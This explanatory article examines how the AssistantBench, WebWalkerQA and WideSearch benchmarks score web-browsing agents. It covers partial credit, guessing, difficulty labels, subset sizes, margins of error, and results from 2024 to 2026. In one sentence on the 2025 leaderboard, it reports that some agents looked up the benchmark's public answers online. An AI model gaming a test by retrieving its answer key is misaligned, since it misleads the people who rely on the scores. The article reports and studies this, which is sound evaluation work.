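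Some wrong numbers get nearly full credit with either logarithm base. Another task asks for the lowest price of a single-family house sold in January 2023 in Queen Anne, a neighbourhood of Seattle. The answer is $1,010,000. During the tests, a search for this task returned Queen Anne's median home price for April 2024, which was $1.0 million. An agent that submitted this figure would have scored at least 0.99.

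Structured answers consist of key-value pairs, and the task text specifies the keys. The scorer compares the values under matching keys using the rule for strings or numbers, and a missing key scores 0. Recall is the average score over the pairs in the reference answer, precision is the average over the submitted pairs, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

For example, the reference answer to a question about the cheapest way to mail a DVD from Hartford, Connecticut, to Colombia is "sender: USPS, price: 41.75". The table shows how three answers would score if the logarithm is base 10.

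| Submitted answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sender USPS, price 50 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sender USPS, no price | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Sender FedEx, price 50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The third answer would send the user to the wrong company, yet it earns almost half the credit because its price is close.

### Accuracy, answer rate, precision and exact match

AssistantBench summarises an agent's results with four figures. The code for its leaderboard, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, computes them as follows:

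- Accuracy is the mean score over all tasks, with 0 for each unanswered one.
- The answer rate is the share of tasks that the agent answered.
- Precision is the mean score over the answered tasks only.
- Exact match is the share of all tasks with a score of exactly 1.

"Accuracy" is therefore a macro average of partial credit, while exact match is the success rate. "Precision" here also differs from precision in the F1 formula, which is the share of submitted items that are correct.

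If an agent answers four tasks out of ten and scores 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 on them, its accuracy is 20%, its answer rate 40%, its precision 50% and its exact match 10%. Since unanswered tasks add nothing to the total, accuracy equals the answer rate times precision. An agent can raise its accuracy by answering better or by answering more often.

### In 2024, guessing beat browsing

Yoran and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo in several set-ups. The closed-book versions had no web access. Others could run up to ten Google searches and read the results. Two agents, SeeAct and the team's extension of it, SPA (See-Plan-Act), could browse web pages for up to 30 steps per task. SPA keeps a plan and a record of what it has found, and it can also search Google, open a given address or go back a page.

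These are the results on the 181 test tasks, in per cent. "One example" means that the prompt contained a worked example.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Answer rate | Precision | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-book, no example | 16.5 | 53.6 | 30.7 | 6.1 |
| Closed-book, one example | 22.2 | 89.5 | 24.8 | 8.3 |
| Search, no example | 11.8 | 60.2 | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| Search, one example | 10.7 | 48.1 | 22.4 | 3.9 |
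| SeeAct | 4.1 | 15.5 | 26.3 | 2.2 |
| SPA | 11.1 | 35.9 | 30.9 | 5.5 |
| SPA, then closed-book | 25.2 | 91.7 | 27.5 | 9.9 |

The closed-book model with one example in its prompt had twice SPA's accuracy because it answered 162 tasks, while SPA answered 65. Its precision, the average score on the tasks it answered, was lower than SPA's. Adding the example raised the closed-book model's accuracy by nearly 6 points and lowered its precision by about the same amount.

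SPA gave no answer in 80% of its 30 errors on the 33 development tasks. This was usually because it took a wrong route, got stuck in a loop, failed to operate a page, or crashed, rather than out of caution. Only one error involved seeing the right answer and not returning it. Accuracy was highest for runs of about 10 steps and near zero for runs shorter than 5 steps or longer than 15.

In the last row of the table, the closed-book model answered whenever SPA did not. This raised accuracy from 11.1% to 25.2%, the best result for GPT-4-Turbo. The fallback added 101 answers, which earned about 25 points of credit, an average of 0.25 each. Judging by the exact-match figures, only 8 of the 101 got full marks. Most of the gain came from partly correct answers, and the many answers that earned no credit did not lower accuracy.

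Under this scoring rule, guessing never lowers an agent's score. Penalizing wrong answers would change the ranking. If the scorer deducted half a point for every point of credit that an answer missed, SPA would score about −1%, the combination −8% and the closed-book model −11%. An agent that left every task blank would score 0, higher than all three.

The right penalty depends on the user. Someone who plans to check every answer may welcome a guess, but relying on the closed-book guesses would be risky. Of the wrong ones the team examined, 85% contained invented facts, such as made-up ticket prices for a children's museum, and the other 15% were out of date. Precision alone would not be a better target, because an agent could maximise it by answering only the task it was most sure of.

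The pattern was the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its closed-book accuracy with one example was 21.9%, compared with 12.9% for SPA and 26.4% for the combination. SPA again had the higher precision, 37.7% compared with 28.8%.

### Partial credit on FanOutQA

Yoran and colleagues also tested the agents on part of FanOutQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. To answer one, an agent must find the Human Development Index rankings of the countries that joined NATO after 2005. They took questions with at most five answers, removed those on which the closed-book model scored more than 0.5, and then removed or fixed ambiguous and outdated ones. This left 31 questions.

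The closed-book model had the highest accuracy even on questions chosen because it did badly on them, at 40.9% compared with SPA's 30.0%. It answered every question but got none entirely right, while SPA answered 61.3% of them and got three entirely right.

The answer format probably helped the closed-book model. Each entry in an answer pairs a name with a value, such as a country and its ranking. A model that remembers which countries joined NATO can get half the credit (0.5) for the names alone, even if its rankings are useless.

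### Difficulty levels based on memory

AssistantBench bases each task's difficulty level on how well GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered it without web access, given one example. A task is easy if both scored at least 0.5 on it, medium if only one did, and hard if neither did. The levels were meant to help later researchers focus on tasks that models could not answer from memory.

The table gives GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy at each level, in per cent.

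| Set-up | Easy (9 tasks) | Medium (56) | Hard (116) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-book, one example | 82.1 | 49.7 | 4.2 |
| Search, one example | 80.0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| SeeAct | 28.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| SPA | 29.5 | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| SPA, then closed-book | 80.7 | 42.7 | 12.4 |

The scores in the first row fall steeply partly because the same model's answers helped to set the difficulty levels. SPA scored only 3 points lower on hard tasks than on medium ones, and SeeAct's scores on the two levels were nearly the same. The easy level has too few tasks to support strong conclusions. SPA did better than the closed-book model on the hard tasks, which is the clearest sign in these results that browsing helped.

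Many of the medium labels may reflect luck. Both models passed 9 tasks and only one model passed another 56, which makes 74 passes in total, or an average of 37 each. If each model had passed 37 of the 181 tasks at random, about seven or eight would overlap by chance, close to the actual nine. Partial credit makes lucky passes easy. If the logarithm is base 10, a guess within a factor of about three of the right number scores at least 0.5.

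The difficulty labels also become outdated, because they are based on what two models from 2024 could produce from memory, and the leaderboard code reads a fixed label for each task. Models trained on later or larger collections of text may be able to answer some "hard" tasks from memory. If a new agent does well on those tasks, a tester would have to run the same model without web access to find out how much of the improvement came from browsing.

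### Expert tasks were not consistently harder

Yoran and colleagues also broke GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy down by task set. The table appears to cover all 214 tasks, because the answer rates for each set correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if the development tasks are included.

| Set-up | Expert (%) | General (%) | Crowd-written (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPA | 7.6 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| SeeAct | 9.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
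| Search, one example | 11.4 | 7.9 | 13.3 |
| Search, no example | 9.7 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| Closed-book, one example | 19.5 | 29.7 | 18.7 |
| Closed-book, no example | 11.3 | 15.8 | 19.6 |

SeeAct did best on the expert tasks, which the team attributes to most of them needing only one page. That would make sense for an agent without a memory component, but SeeAct answered only ten expert tasks and earned about four points of credit on them in total.

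SPA also did worst on the same expert tasks, even though it answered more of them (45%) than of the others (about 31%). Its precision was 16.9% on the expert set, against about 39% on the other two. Perhaps it found an answer more easily when one page was enough, but was worse at recognising the right one in a specialised field. With 42 tasks, chance could also explain a good part of the difference.

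### Scores from 2025

The newer results come from the 33 development tasks, whose answers are public. In March 2025, Inspect Evals reported an accuracy of 32.4% for GPT-4-Turbo without web access and with one example in the prompt. Its results table compares this with the 22.2% from 2024, which comes from the test set. Yoran and colleagues had measured 23.7% on the same 33 development tasks. The gap of about 9 points equals about three tasks, and could be due to chance or to differences in the prompts or scorer.

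Web access lowered GPT-4o's score too. Without an example in its prompt, it scored 30.1% from memory. With a search tool, it scored 6.9%, because it answered only 30% of the tasks, down from 88%. With both search and a full browser, it answered 94% of the tasks but scored only 20.1%.

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers more recent models, all tested with the Browser-Use scaffold. Its AssistantBench page lists 15 results, each from a single run of 33 tasks.

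| Model | Accuracy (%) | Cost of the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3, medium | 38.81 | $15.15 |
| GPT-5, medium | 35.23 | $41.69 |
| o4-mini, low | 28.05 | $9.22 |
| o4-mini, high | 23.84 | $16.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.39 | $14.15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.69 | $56.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high | 13.75 | $779.72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 13.08 | $16.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high | 11.80 | $99.23 |
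| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 8.75 | $18.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7.26 | $385.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.09 | $75.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.62 | $2.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.03 | $12.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 0.00 | $5.30 |

Eleven of the 15 scored below the 23.7% that GPT-4-Turbo reached from memory in 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, is unlikely to have been worse at finding facts with a browser than a much older model was without one.

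This is partly because agents on AssistantBench are told not to guess. The accuracy score gives no credit for withholding an answer, and Kapoor and colleagues found from the logs that the instruction lowered the accuracy of some models. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, sometimes found the information it needed but gave no answer because it wasn't sure it was sufficient.

The same conflict may affect the top two places. Peter Kirgis, a member of the leaderboard's team, wrote in a September 2025 post on the Princeton University site that GPT-5 had higher precision than o3 and guessed less. The table ranks o3 first because it uses accuracy alone. It doesn't show answer rate or precision, so a reader cannot tell whether a model that scored 7% gave wrong answers or mostly gave none.

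The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is also only slightly more than one task's worth of credit. For scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.39 over 33 tasks, the standard error can be as large as 8.5 points, which is too large to rank models with similar scores or to tell whether more reasoning helps. Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on the "high" setting and o4-mini scored lower, but both differences were under 7 points. Some agents also looked up the benchmark's answers online, which they could do because the answers to these 33 tasks are public.

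The table includes no model newer than September 2025, so it says little about the agents of late 2026.

Anyone who runs the benchmark now would also need to recheck the reference answers. Yoran and colleagues judged that the answers to 41% of the tasks were unlikely to change within a year but could change later. These answers include details of local businesses, such as gym timetables. An agent that correctly reads a gym's current timetable could lose credit because the reference answer dates from 2024.

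## WebWalkerQA: one page or two, near the home page or deep in the site

WebWalkerQA grades a question's difficulty by whether the answer is on one page of a website or two, and whether it is near the home page or several levels down. AssistantBench instead grades difficulty by whether two language models could answer the question from memory. Wu, Yin and colleagues published WebWalkerQA's 680 questions in *WebWalker* in January 2025.

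The agent receives a question and the address of a home page, and has to find the answer by following links on that website. One question is where and when the Materials Research Society will hold its 2025 Fall Meeting. The answer is Boston, from November 30 to December 5. The agent can only click, so it can't type into a search box. WebWalkerQA is meant to test whether models can find information that search engines tend to miss because it is several clicks into a site.

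### From official websites to 680 questions

The questions come from the official websites of conferences, organisations, games and university computer science departments. A program followed the links from each home page and saved the pages it reached. GPT-4o then wrote questions, some from a single page and some from two pages of the same site.

GPT-4o also checked the questions. It rejected a two-page question if either page alone was enough to answer it, or if one of the pages only supplied background. It rejected a one-page question if the answer already appeared on another page, which represented what the agent knew at the start. It also rejected questions for long answers or unnatural wording. Human annotators then corrected and rewrote the remaining questions. The final set draws on 1,373 pages. The team has about 14,000 more questions that humans have not carefully checked, and suggests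 using them as training data.

The difficulty level of a single-source question is the depth of its page. For a multi-source question, Wu and colleagues add the depths of the two pages, so a sum of 6 can mean two pages at depth 3, or one at depth 2 and one at depth 4.

| Level | Single-source: depth of the page | Multi-source: sum of the two depths | Questions of each type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
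| Easy | 2 | 2–4 | 80 |
| Medium | 3 | 4–6 | 140 |
| Hard | 4 | 6–8 | 120 |

The published difficulty ranges for multi-source questions overlap. A sum of 4 could be easy or medium, a sum of 6 could be medium or hard, and the paper gives no rule for deciding. If questions with the same sum ended up at different levels, the scores would make depth seem to matter less than it does.

### Why accuracy is nearly the same as F1 here

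The score, which Wu and colleagues call accuracy, is a success rate with GPT-4 as the judge model.

Scoring WebWalkerQA by F1 on answer items would give nearly the same result as accuracy, because the question writers kept only short answers, normally a single name, place or date. When the reference and the agent's answer each have one item, the two scores are equal.

The two scores can still differ on a few questions. The answer to the MRS question is a place and a range of dates. If a scorer counted these as two items, an agent with the right city and the wrong dates would get an F1 of 2 × 1/(2 + 2), or 0.50, but the judge should mark the answer wrong. F1 can also be lower than the judge's score, because the judge's instructions allow extra information that doesn't contradict the rest. An agent that added the name of the conference venue would still get full marks from the judge, but its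 F1 would be 0.80, with three submitted items and two in the reference.

### Results for an agent that clicks

Wu and colleagues tested several models with their own method, WebWalker, which uses a model in two roles. The explorer chooses the next link, for at most 15 steps, and the critic notes useful information and decides when there is enough to answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, and the text below it explains the last column.

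| Type and level | Correct answers | Accuracy (%) | 95% margin (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-source, easy | 44 of 80 | 55.0 | ±10.9 |
| Single-source, medium | 70 of 140 | 50.0 | ±8.3 |
| Single-source, hard | 36 of 120 | 30.0 | ±8.2 |
| Multi-source, easy | 38 of 80 | 47.5 | ±10.9 |
| Multi-source, medium | 48 of 140 | 34.3 | ±7.9 |
| Multi-source, hard | 19 of 120 | 15.8 | ±6.5 |
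| All questions | 255 of 680 | 37.5 | ±3.6 |

Accuracy fell with depth, and at every level it was lower for questions that needed two pages than for those that needed one. Successful runs also took more actions on deeper pages, averaging 3.0 on easy single-source questions and 6.0 on hard ones. For this kind of agent, depth therefore measures difficulty much like the step counts that set the levels in Online-Mind2Web.

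Wu and colleagues also measure efficiency by the number of actions, but they count only runs that ended in a correct answer, so a weak agent that solves only the shallow questions gets a low count. With ReAct, a simpler method in which one model alternates between reasoning and acting, the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 3.0 actions and GPT-4o averaged 3.8. But GPT-4o was right about twice as often (33.8% against 16.0%), so Qwen2.5-7B's lower count is weak evidence of efficiency.

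A question can be difficult because of the reasoning it requires as well as the depth of the page. One question requires finding a page about a conference lounge and then calculating a time from its details, so an agent can reach the page and still get the calculation wrong.

### How much 80 questions can show

The margins in the table treat each group of questions as a random sample of all the questions that the same method could produce. For an accuracy p on n questions, the 95% margin is

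margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.55 and n = 80, the margin of error is about 11 points, so GPT-4o's score of 55.0% on easy single-source questions is compatible with a true accuracy of about 44% to 66%. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin requires four times as many questions. A margin of 3 points around a score of 50% would require 1,067 questions in one cell of the grid, which is more than the whole benchmark has.

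The margin for a difference between two cells is wider than either cell's own, because both scores are uncertain.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% margin (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-source, easy and medium | 5.0 | ±13.7 |
| Single-source, medium and hard | 20.0 | ±11.7 |
| Multi-source, easy and medium | 13.2 | ±13.5 |
| Multi-source, medium and hard | 18.5 | ±10.2 |
| Easy, one page and two | 7.5 | ±15.4 |
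| Medium, one page and two | 15.7 | ±11.4 |
| Hard, one page and two | 14.2 | ±10.5 |

Scores clearly drop from medium to hard for both types of question, and at both of those levels they are clearly lower when a question needs a second page. The results don't show that easy single-source questions are easier than medium ones, or that needing a second page makes an easy question harder.

Testing more models on the same questions doesn't solve this. All six models that Wu and colleagues ran with WebWalker did worst on the hard questions of each type, which is reassuring, but they all answered the same 80 easy questions. If those were unusually tricky, every model's score would be lower. Several questions can also come from one website, so the true margins are probably somewhat wider than the formula gives.

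Small differences between methods need the same caution. GPT-4o scored 35.3% with Reflexion, a method in which the model reviews its own earlier attempts, and 37.5% with WebWalker, a gap of 15 questions. With WebWalker, it answered 10 more easy multi-source questions correctly and 10 more medium ones, but five fewer in total across the other four combinations of difficulty and question type. This pattern would make sense if the critic's notes help the model combine information from two pages. But the margin of error for the overall difference is about 5 percentage points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. Comparing the methods question by question could be more precise.

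### Domains and languages

The published domain shares are 24.0% for conferences, 7.9% for organisations, 46.3% for education and 24.0% for games. They add up to 102.2%, which would be 695 questions instead of 680, so at least one of them is wrong.

If the organisation share is right, that domain has about 54 questions, so an accuracy of 37.5% has a margin of error of 13 points. Even a 14-point gap between organisations and conferences could be due to chance, because the margin of error for that difference is about 15 points.

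Wu and colleagues report that WebWalker, running on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen-Plus, did relatively well on conference websites. They suggest this is because the links on those sites have clearer labels. Accuracy was similar in Chinese and English. About 411 questions (60.5%) start from a Chinese home page and about 269 (39.5%) from an English one, which is enough to rule out a large gap between the languages, but not one of 5 percentage points.

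A newer experiment found a bigger difference between domains. *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of giving GPT-5.6-Luna access to the web. The paper's own method, also called Web$hell, converts each page into a list of labelled facts and controls. Another method, Fetch-then-Explore, saves pages as plain text and searches the files. Fetch-then-Explore scored 63.6% overall but only 52.3% on game websites, while Web$hell scored between 63.5% and 69.7% in all four domains. Fetch-then-Explore did better than Web$hell on education. The experiment used only 420 of the 680 questions, so the game domain probably had about 100, with a margin of error of 10 points. The same model can apparently have different weak domains depending on how it reads web pages, although one result on about 100 questions is weak evidence.

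### Depth matters less to an agent that can search

Wu and colleagues also gave the questions to commercial systems that use a search engine. The table compares these systems' accuracy, in per cent, with the clicking agent's.

| System | Single, easy | Single, medium | Single, hard | Multi, easy | Multi, medium | Multi, hard | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with WebWalker | 55.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 47.5 | 34.3 | 15.8 | 37.5 |
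| Tongyi | 41.3 | 45.0 | 41.7 | 40.0 | 41.4 | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| Kimi | 77.5 | 41.4 | 40.8 | 26.3 | 26.4 | 22.5 | 37.4 |
| ERNIE | 52.5 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 21.3 | 18.6 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| Gemini-Search | 40.0 | 32.1 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 23.6 | 17.5 | 27.9 |
| Doubao | 45.0 | 15.0 | 18.3 | 13.8 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 16.8 |

Tongyi had the best overall score. Both Tongyi and the benchmark come from Alibaba. Tongyi's accuracy hardly depended on the labels, and all six of its results are compatible with a constant accuracy of about 41%. ERNIE scored 9 points higher on hard multi-source questions than on easy ones. That difference could be chance, since the margin of error is 12 points, but there is no sign of the expected decline.

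A search engine can go straight to a page, while an agent that clicks has to choose correctly at every level. If it picks the right link 80% of the time and never goes back, it reaches a page two clicks away 64% of the time and a page four clicks away 41% of the time. With a search engine, both pages can be one query away if the engine has indexed them. The difficulty then depends on how distinctive the question's wording is and how highly the engine ranks the page, which the depth labels don't record. The labels also don't reflect differences between search systems. ERNIE's developer, Baidu, runs a Chinese search engine, and Wu and colleagues suggest that ERNIE may search Chinese content better than other systems do.

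Depth still had some effect. Kimi, ERNIE and Doubao did much better on easy single-source questions than on medium ones, perhaps because search engines index and rank pages near the home page more reliably. From medium to hard, however, mean accuracy across all seven search systems in the study, including two open-source ones, fell by only about 1 point for each type of question, while GPT-4o with WebWalker lost 20 points on single-source questions and 18 on multi-source ones.

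Wu and colleagues instead conclude that search engines still struggle with deeply buried content. The low overall accuracy and the drop from easy to medium questions support this conclusion, but comparing the scores on medium and hard questions does not.

The number of pages a question required affected scores more consistently than how deep those pages were in the site. Kimi dropped from 77.5% on easy single-source questions to 26.3% on easy multi-source ones, perhaps because one query can find the page for half the question and miss the other half. Tongyi had no such drop on the easy questions, so the effect of needing more than one page also varies by system.

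Little of these scores comes from what the models already knew. Without web access, o1-preview answered 9.9% of the questions correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro 8.1%. Many of the facts were too recent. For example, a model whose knowledge ended in October 2023 would be unlikely to know where a 2025 conference was held. Newer models may well know some of these facts.

Wu and colleagues combined searching with clicking by adding WebWalker's notes to the results of a simple Google-based system. Accuracy rose at every level, with the largest gain on multi-source questions. In this test, WebWalker received the home page's address, which someone using a search engine would usually have to find first.

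Kim and colleagues' results suggest that good scores on WebWalkerQA no longer require much skill in operating websites. Their Fetch-then-Explore agent ranked second of four on WebWalkerQA but completed only 26.4% of WebArena-Verified, a benchmark of tasks such as reordering products on simulated websites. The other three agents each completed more than 57%.

### The mix of questions changes the ranking

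The overall accuracy is a weighted average of the six cells:

overall accuracy = sum over cells of (share of the questions in the cell × accuracy in the cell)

By design, 24% of WebWalkerQA's questions are easy, 41% are medium and 35% are hard, and half are multi-source. If every combination of difficulty and source type had equal weight, GPT-4o with WebWalker would score 38.8% instead of 37.5%. Other mixes change the score more. The table varies only the shares and keeps the accuracy for each combination the same.

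| Mix of questions | GPT-4o with WebWalker (%) | Kimi (%) | Tongyi (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 37.5 | 37.4 | 40.7 |
| 50% easy, 30% medium, 20% hard | 42.9 | 42.4 | 40.9 |
| 20% easy, 30% medium, 50% hard | 34.4 | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| Single-source only | 44.1 | 49.7 | 42.9 |
| Multi-source only | 30.9 | 25.0 | 38.5 |

(The second and third mixes keep equal numbers of single-source and multi-source questions at each level.)

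Each of the three systems comes first under at least one mix of questions. Tongyi leads with the published shares, GPT-4o with WebWalker leads narrowly when half the questions are easy, and Kimi leads when every question needs only one page. Tongyi's total depends the least on difficulty level because its accuracy is about the same at every level.

The right mix of question types depends on the purpose. A company whose customers mostly look up single facts might reasonably prefer Kimi's results to Tongyi's, even though Tongyi scores higher overall. Readers need all six cell scores to weigh the question types for their own purpose, and many later papers publish only the total.

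### Scores in 2026: all the questions, or some of them

Accuracy has risen a lot since the first results, but the newer scores come from different selections of questions. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested NIS-Agent, which judges search results separately from its search history so that it doesn't keep using a bad query. *A-MapReduce* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that divides a large search into many small ones and runs them in parallel.

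| Agent | Model | Questions | Accuracy (%) | 95% margin (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebWalker | GPT-4o | All 680 | 37.5 | ±3.6 |
| smolagents DR | GPT-4o | 200, random | 46.5 | ±6.9 |
| NIS-Agent | GPT-4o | 200, random | 57.5 | ±6.9 |
| NIS-Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 200, random | 68.5 | ±6.4 |
| NIS-Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | All 680 | 69.3 | ±3.5 |
| NIS-Agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200, random | 75.0 | ±6.0 |
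| A-MapReduce | GPT-5-mini | 120, selected | 62.5 | ±8.7 |
| Web$hell | GPT-5.6-Luna | 420, pages still usable | 67.1 | ±4.5 |

NIS-Agent has the most recent full-set score, 69.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher, at 75.0%, but on only 200 questions.

Much of the rise came from the harness rather than the model. GPT-4o went from 37.5% with WebWalker to 57.5% with NIS-Agent, which can search Google, read PDFs and look up archived pages. The 20-point gap is far larger than sampling error would explain, though part of it could come from the judge, since Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct instead of GPT-4. A better harness can also matter more than a newer model. GPT-5 scored 52.6% in an agent called MiroFlow, which is lower than GPT-4o's score in NIS-Agent. Zhang and colleagues took the GPT-5 figure from another team's reproduction.

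### Random subsets

Zhang and colleagues report that nearly all earlier methods were tested on random subsets because running the full set is expensive. To check that their own 200 questions were representative, they also ran NIS-Agent on all 680. It scored 68.50% on the subset and 69.26% on the full set, and they conclude that 200 random questions give a reliable estimate.

A random subset favours no agent on average, but the close match was partly luck. If an agent answers 69.3% of the 680 questions correctly, its scores on random samples of 200 will typically miss that figure by 2 or 3 points, and 95% of them will fall within about 5.4 points of it. Only about one in five would come within 0.8 points. The check makes a serious sampling mistake less likely, but it doesn't reduce the 5.4-point margin of error.

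That margin matters when agents' scores are close. NIS-Agent scored 68.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2 points above the 66.5% reported for another agent, MemoBrain, with GLM-4.6. A 2-point gap is four questions out of 200. If two teams each draw their own 200 questions, a difference of up to about 9 points between their agents could be chance.

A subset of 200 is also too small to give reliable scores for each cell of the grid. It would contain about 24 easy single-source questions, and a score of 50% on these would have a margin of error of 20 points. Researchers who can run only 200 questions could at least draw a fixed number from each cell, so that the mix matches the full set, and publish the list so that others can test on the same questions.

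### Selected subsets

Chen and colleagues chose their 120 questions to suit broad, parallel searching, which is what their agent is built for. A language model first picked out the questions that involve two or more entities, which left 217 of the 680. A second check kept those that require several facts about each entity and some comparison or summary at the end.

With GPT-5-mini in every agent, A-MapReduce scored 62.5%, Flash-Searcher 59.2%, OWL 52.5% and smolagents 50.0%. The top two are four questions apart. The comparison is still useful for questions of this kind because all four agents answered the same ones, but it doesn't show which agent would do best on the full set. For the same reason, A-MapReduce's 62.5% can't be ranked against NIS-Agent's 69.3%.

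The first grid shows roughly how much the choice of questions alone could change a score. GPT-4o with WebWalker would score 15.8% if all 120 questions were hard multi-source ones, and 50.0% if they were all medium single-source ones. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of their questions fall in each cell, and their "wide" questions may not be the multi-source ones, since a single page can list several entities.

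Kim and colleagues left out 260 of the 680 questions for a different reason. By October 2026, the reference pages for these questions had disappeared or no longer contained the answer. Removing the questions is sensible, because an agent can't find a fact that is no longer on the website, but the remaining 420 are not a random sample. Pages about past conferences may have vanished more often than pages about university departments, for example, which would change the mix of domains and levels. The depth labels may be out of date even for the remaining questions, because a redesign can move a page closer to the home page or further from it.

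## WideSearch: F1 on cells, F1 on rows and perfect tables

F1 and the success rate are nearly the same on WebWalkerQA because most of its answers are a single item. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks for tables that average about 1,470 cells, and the two scores differ widely. In the first tests, the best F1 on cells was 62.2%, but no agent completed more than 5.1% of the tables without a mistake.

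Researchers at ByteDance released WideSearch in August 2025. It has 200 tasks on 18 topics, 100 in English and 100 in Chinese. Each task consists of a question and the columns required in the answer table. In one task, the agent must list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour name, country, city and venue. The reference answer has 533 rows, or 2,665 cells. Each concert is easy to look up, but the agent has to find all of them and copy every detail correctly.

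### Two hours of work for a person

The tasks started as real users' questions. Annotators rewrote the vague ones and researched the answers. The team then dropped every question that a language model could answer completely from memory, and every question that the annotator answered in less than 10 minutes or with fewer than 10 web pages.

As a last check, the team ran a commercial agent on each remaining task and compared the automatic score for the agent's answer with a score from human experts. If the two scores were less than 95% similar, the team revised the task or its reference answer and repeated the comparison.

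To measure the effort involved, 30 people worked through 100 of the tasks. Two people did each task independently, and the team kept the data from the more accurate person. On average, a task took 2.33 hours and involved 44 web pages.

### From a table to three scores

The scoring program first checks the format. An answer scores zero on every measure if it isn't a valid table or if its columns don't match the requested ones, though small differences in column names are allowed.

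The program then matches the agent's rows to the reference rows using one or more key columns, which identify each row. The key for the concert list is the date. A language model helps match keys that refer to the same thing in different words.

Finally, the program compares the cells in each pair of matched rows, using a separate rule for each column. On the concert list, the date, tour name and country must match exactly, while a judge model, GPT-4.1 by default, accepts any wording for the city or venue that refers to the same place. Other tasks include rules for columns of numbers or web addresses.

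The results go into three scores:

- Item-level F1 counts cells.
- Row-level F1 counts rows, and a row is correct only if all its cells are.
- The success rate counts whole tables, and a table with any missing, extra or wrong cell fails.

Suppose a reference answer lists five libraries with their name, opening year, number of seats and closing time. The name is the key column, and the table has 20 cells.

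| Submitted table | Correct cells | Item F1 | Row F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five libraries, one wrong closing time | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| All five libraries and one that doesn't belong | 20 of 24 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| All five libraries, one wrong name | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All five libraries, every closing time wrong | 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Only three libraries, no errors | 12 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
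| All five libraries, no closing-time column | 15 of 15 | 0 | 0 |

None of these tables counts as a success. A wrong closing time makes one cell wrong, but a wrong name makes all four cells in the row wrong, because the row no longer matches anything in the reference. The table with five wrong closing times has the same item F1 as the table with only three libraries, but it has no usable row for someone who needs all the details. An agent that can't find the closing times should still include the column, because leaving it out reduces the whole score to zero.

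### Results from 2025

Wong and colleagues tested the same models in different set-ups. In the single-agent set-up, one agent had a search tool and a page reader. In the multi-agent set-up, a main agent could split the task among sub-agents working in parallel. The commercial systems were the companies' own products with web browsing. Each system did every task four times, and the table gives the averages in per cent.

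| Model | Set-up | Success rate | Row F1 | Item F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single agent | 2.3 | 31.7 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Multi-agent | 3.6 | 38.5 | 62.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Commercial | 2.5 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | Single agent | 4.5 | 34.0 | 52.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | Multi-agent | 5.1 | 37.8 | 57.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | Commercial | 3.0 | 23.9 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single agent | 1.5 | 30.0 | 51.0 |
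| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Multi-agent | 2.0 | 33.5 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Commercial | 4.3 | 36.6 | 59.1 |
| Kimi K2 | Single agent | 1.1 | 29.7 | 54.4 |
| Kimi K2 | Multi-agent | 3.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Single agent | 0.4 | 20.7 | 41.3 |
| One person | Any tools | 20.0 | 69.2 | 82.4 |

(Wong and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *WideSearch*, put the best success rate at 7%.)

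The human scores come from ten people who did two tasks each, with no time limit and any tools they wanted, including AI assistants. Four of their 20 tables were perfect. With so few tasks, the true success rate for a person working alone could be from about 8% to 42%. Wong and colleagues also write that several people checking each other's work can get close to 100%. That claim appears to rest on how the team produced the reference answers rather than on a separate test.

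The agents did much less research than people. As a single agent, Claude Sonnet 4 made 8 searches and opened 3 pages per task, and DeepSeek-R1 made 3 searches and opened 1 page. In the multi-agent setup, Claude made 28 searches and opened 12 pages. This extra research probably explains part of the improvement.

### Claude finds more cells, o3 completes more tables

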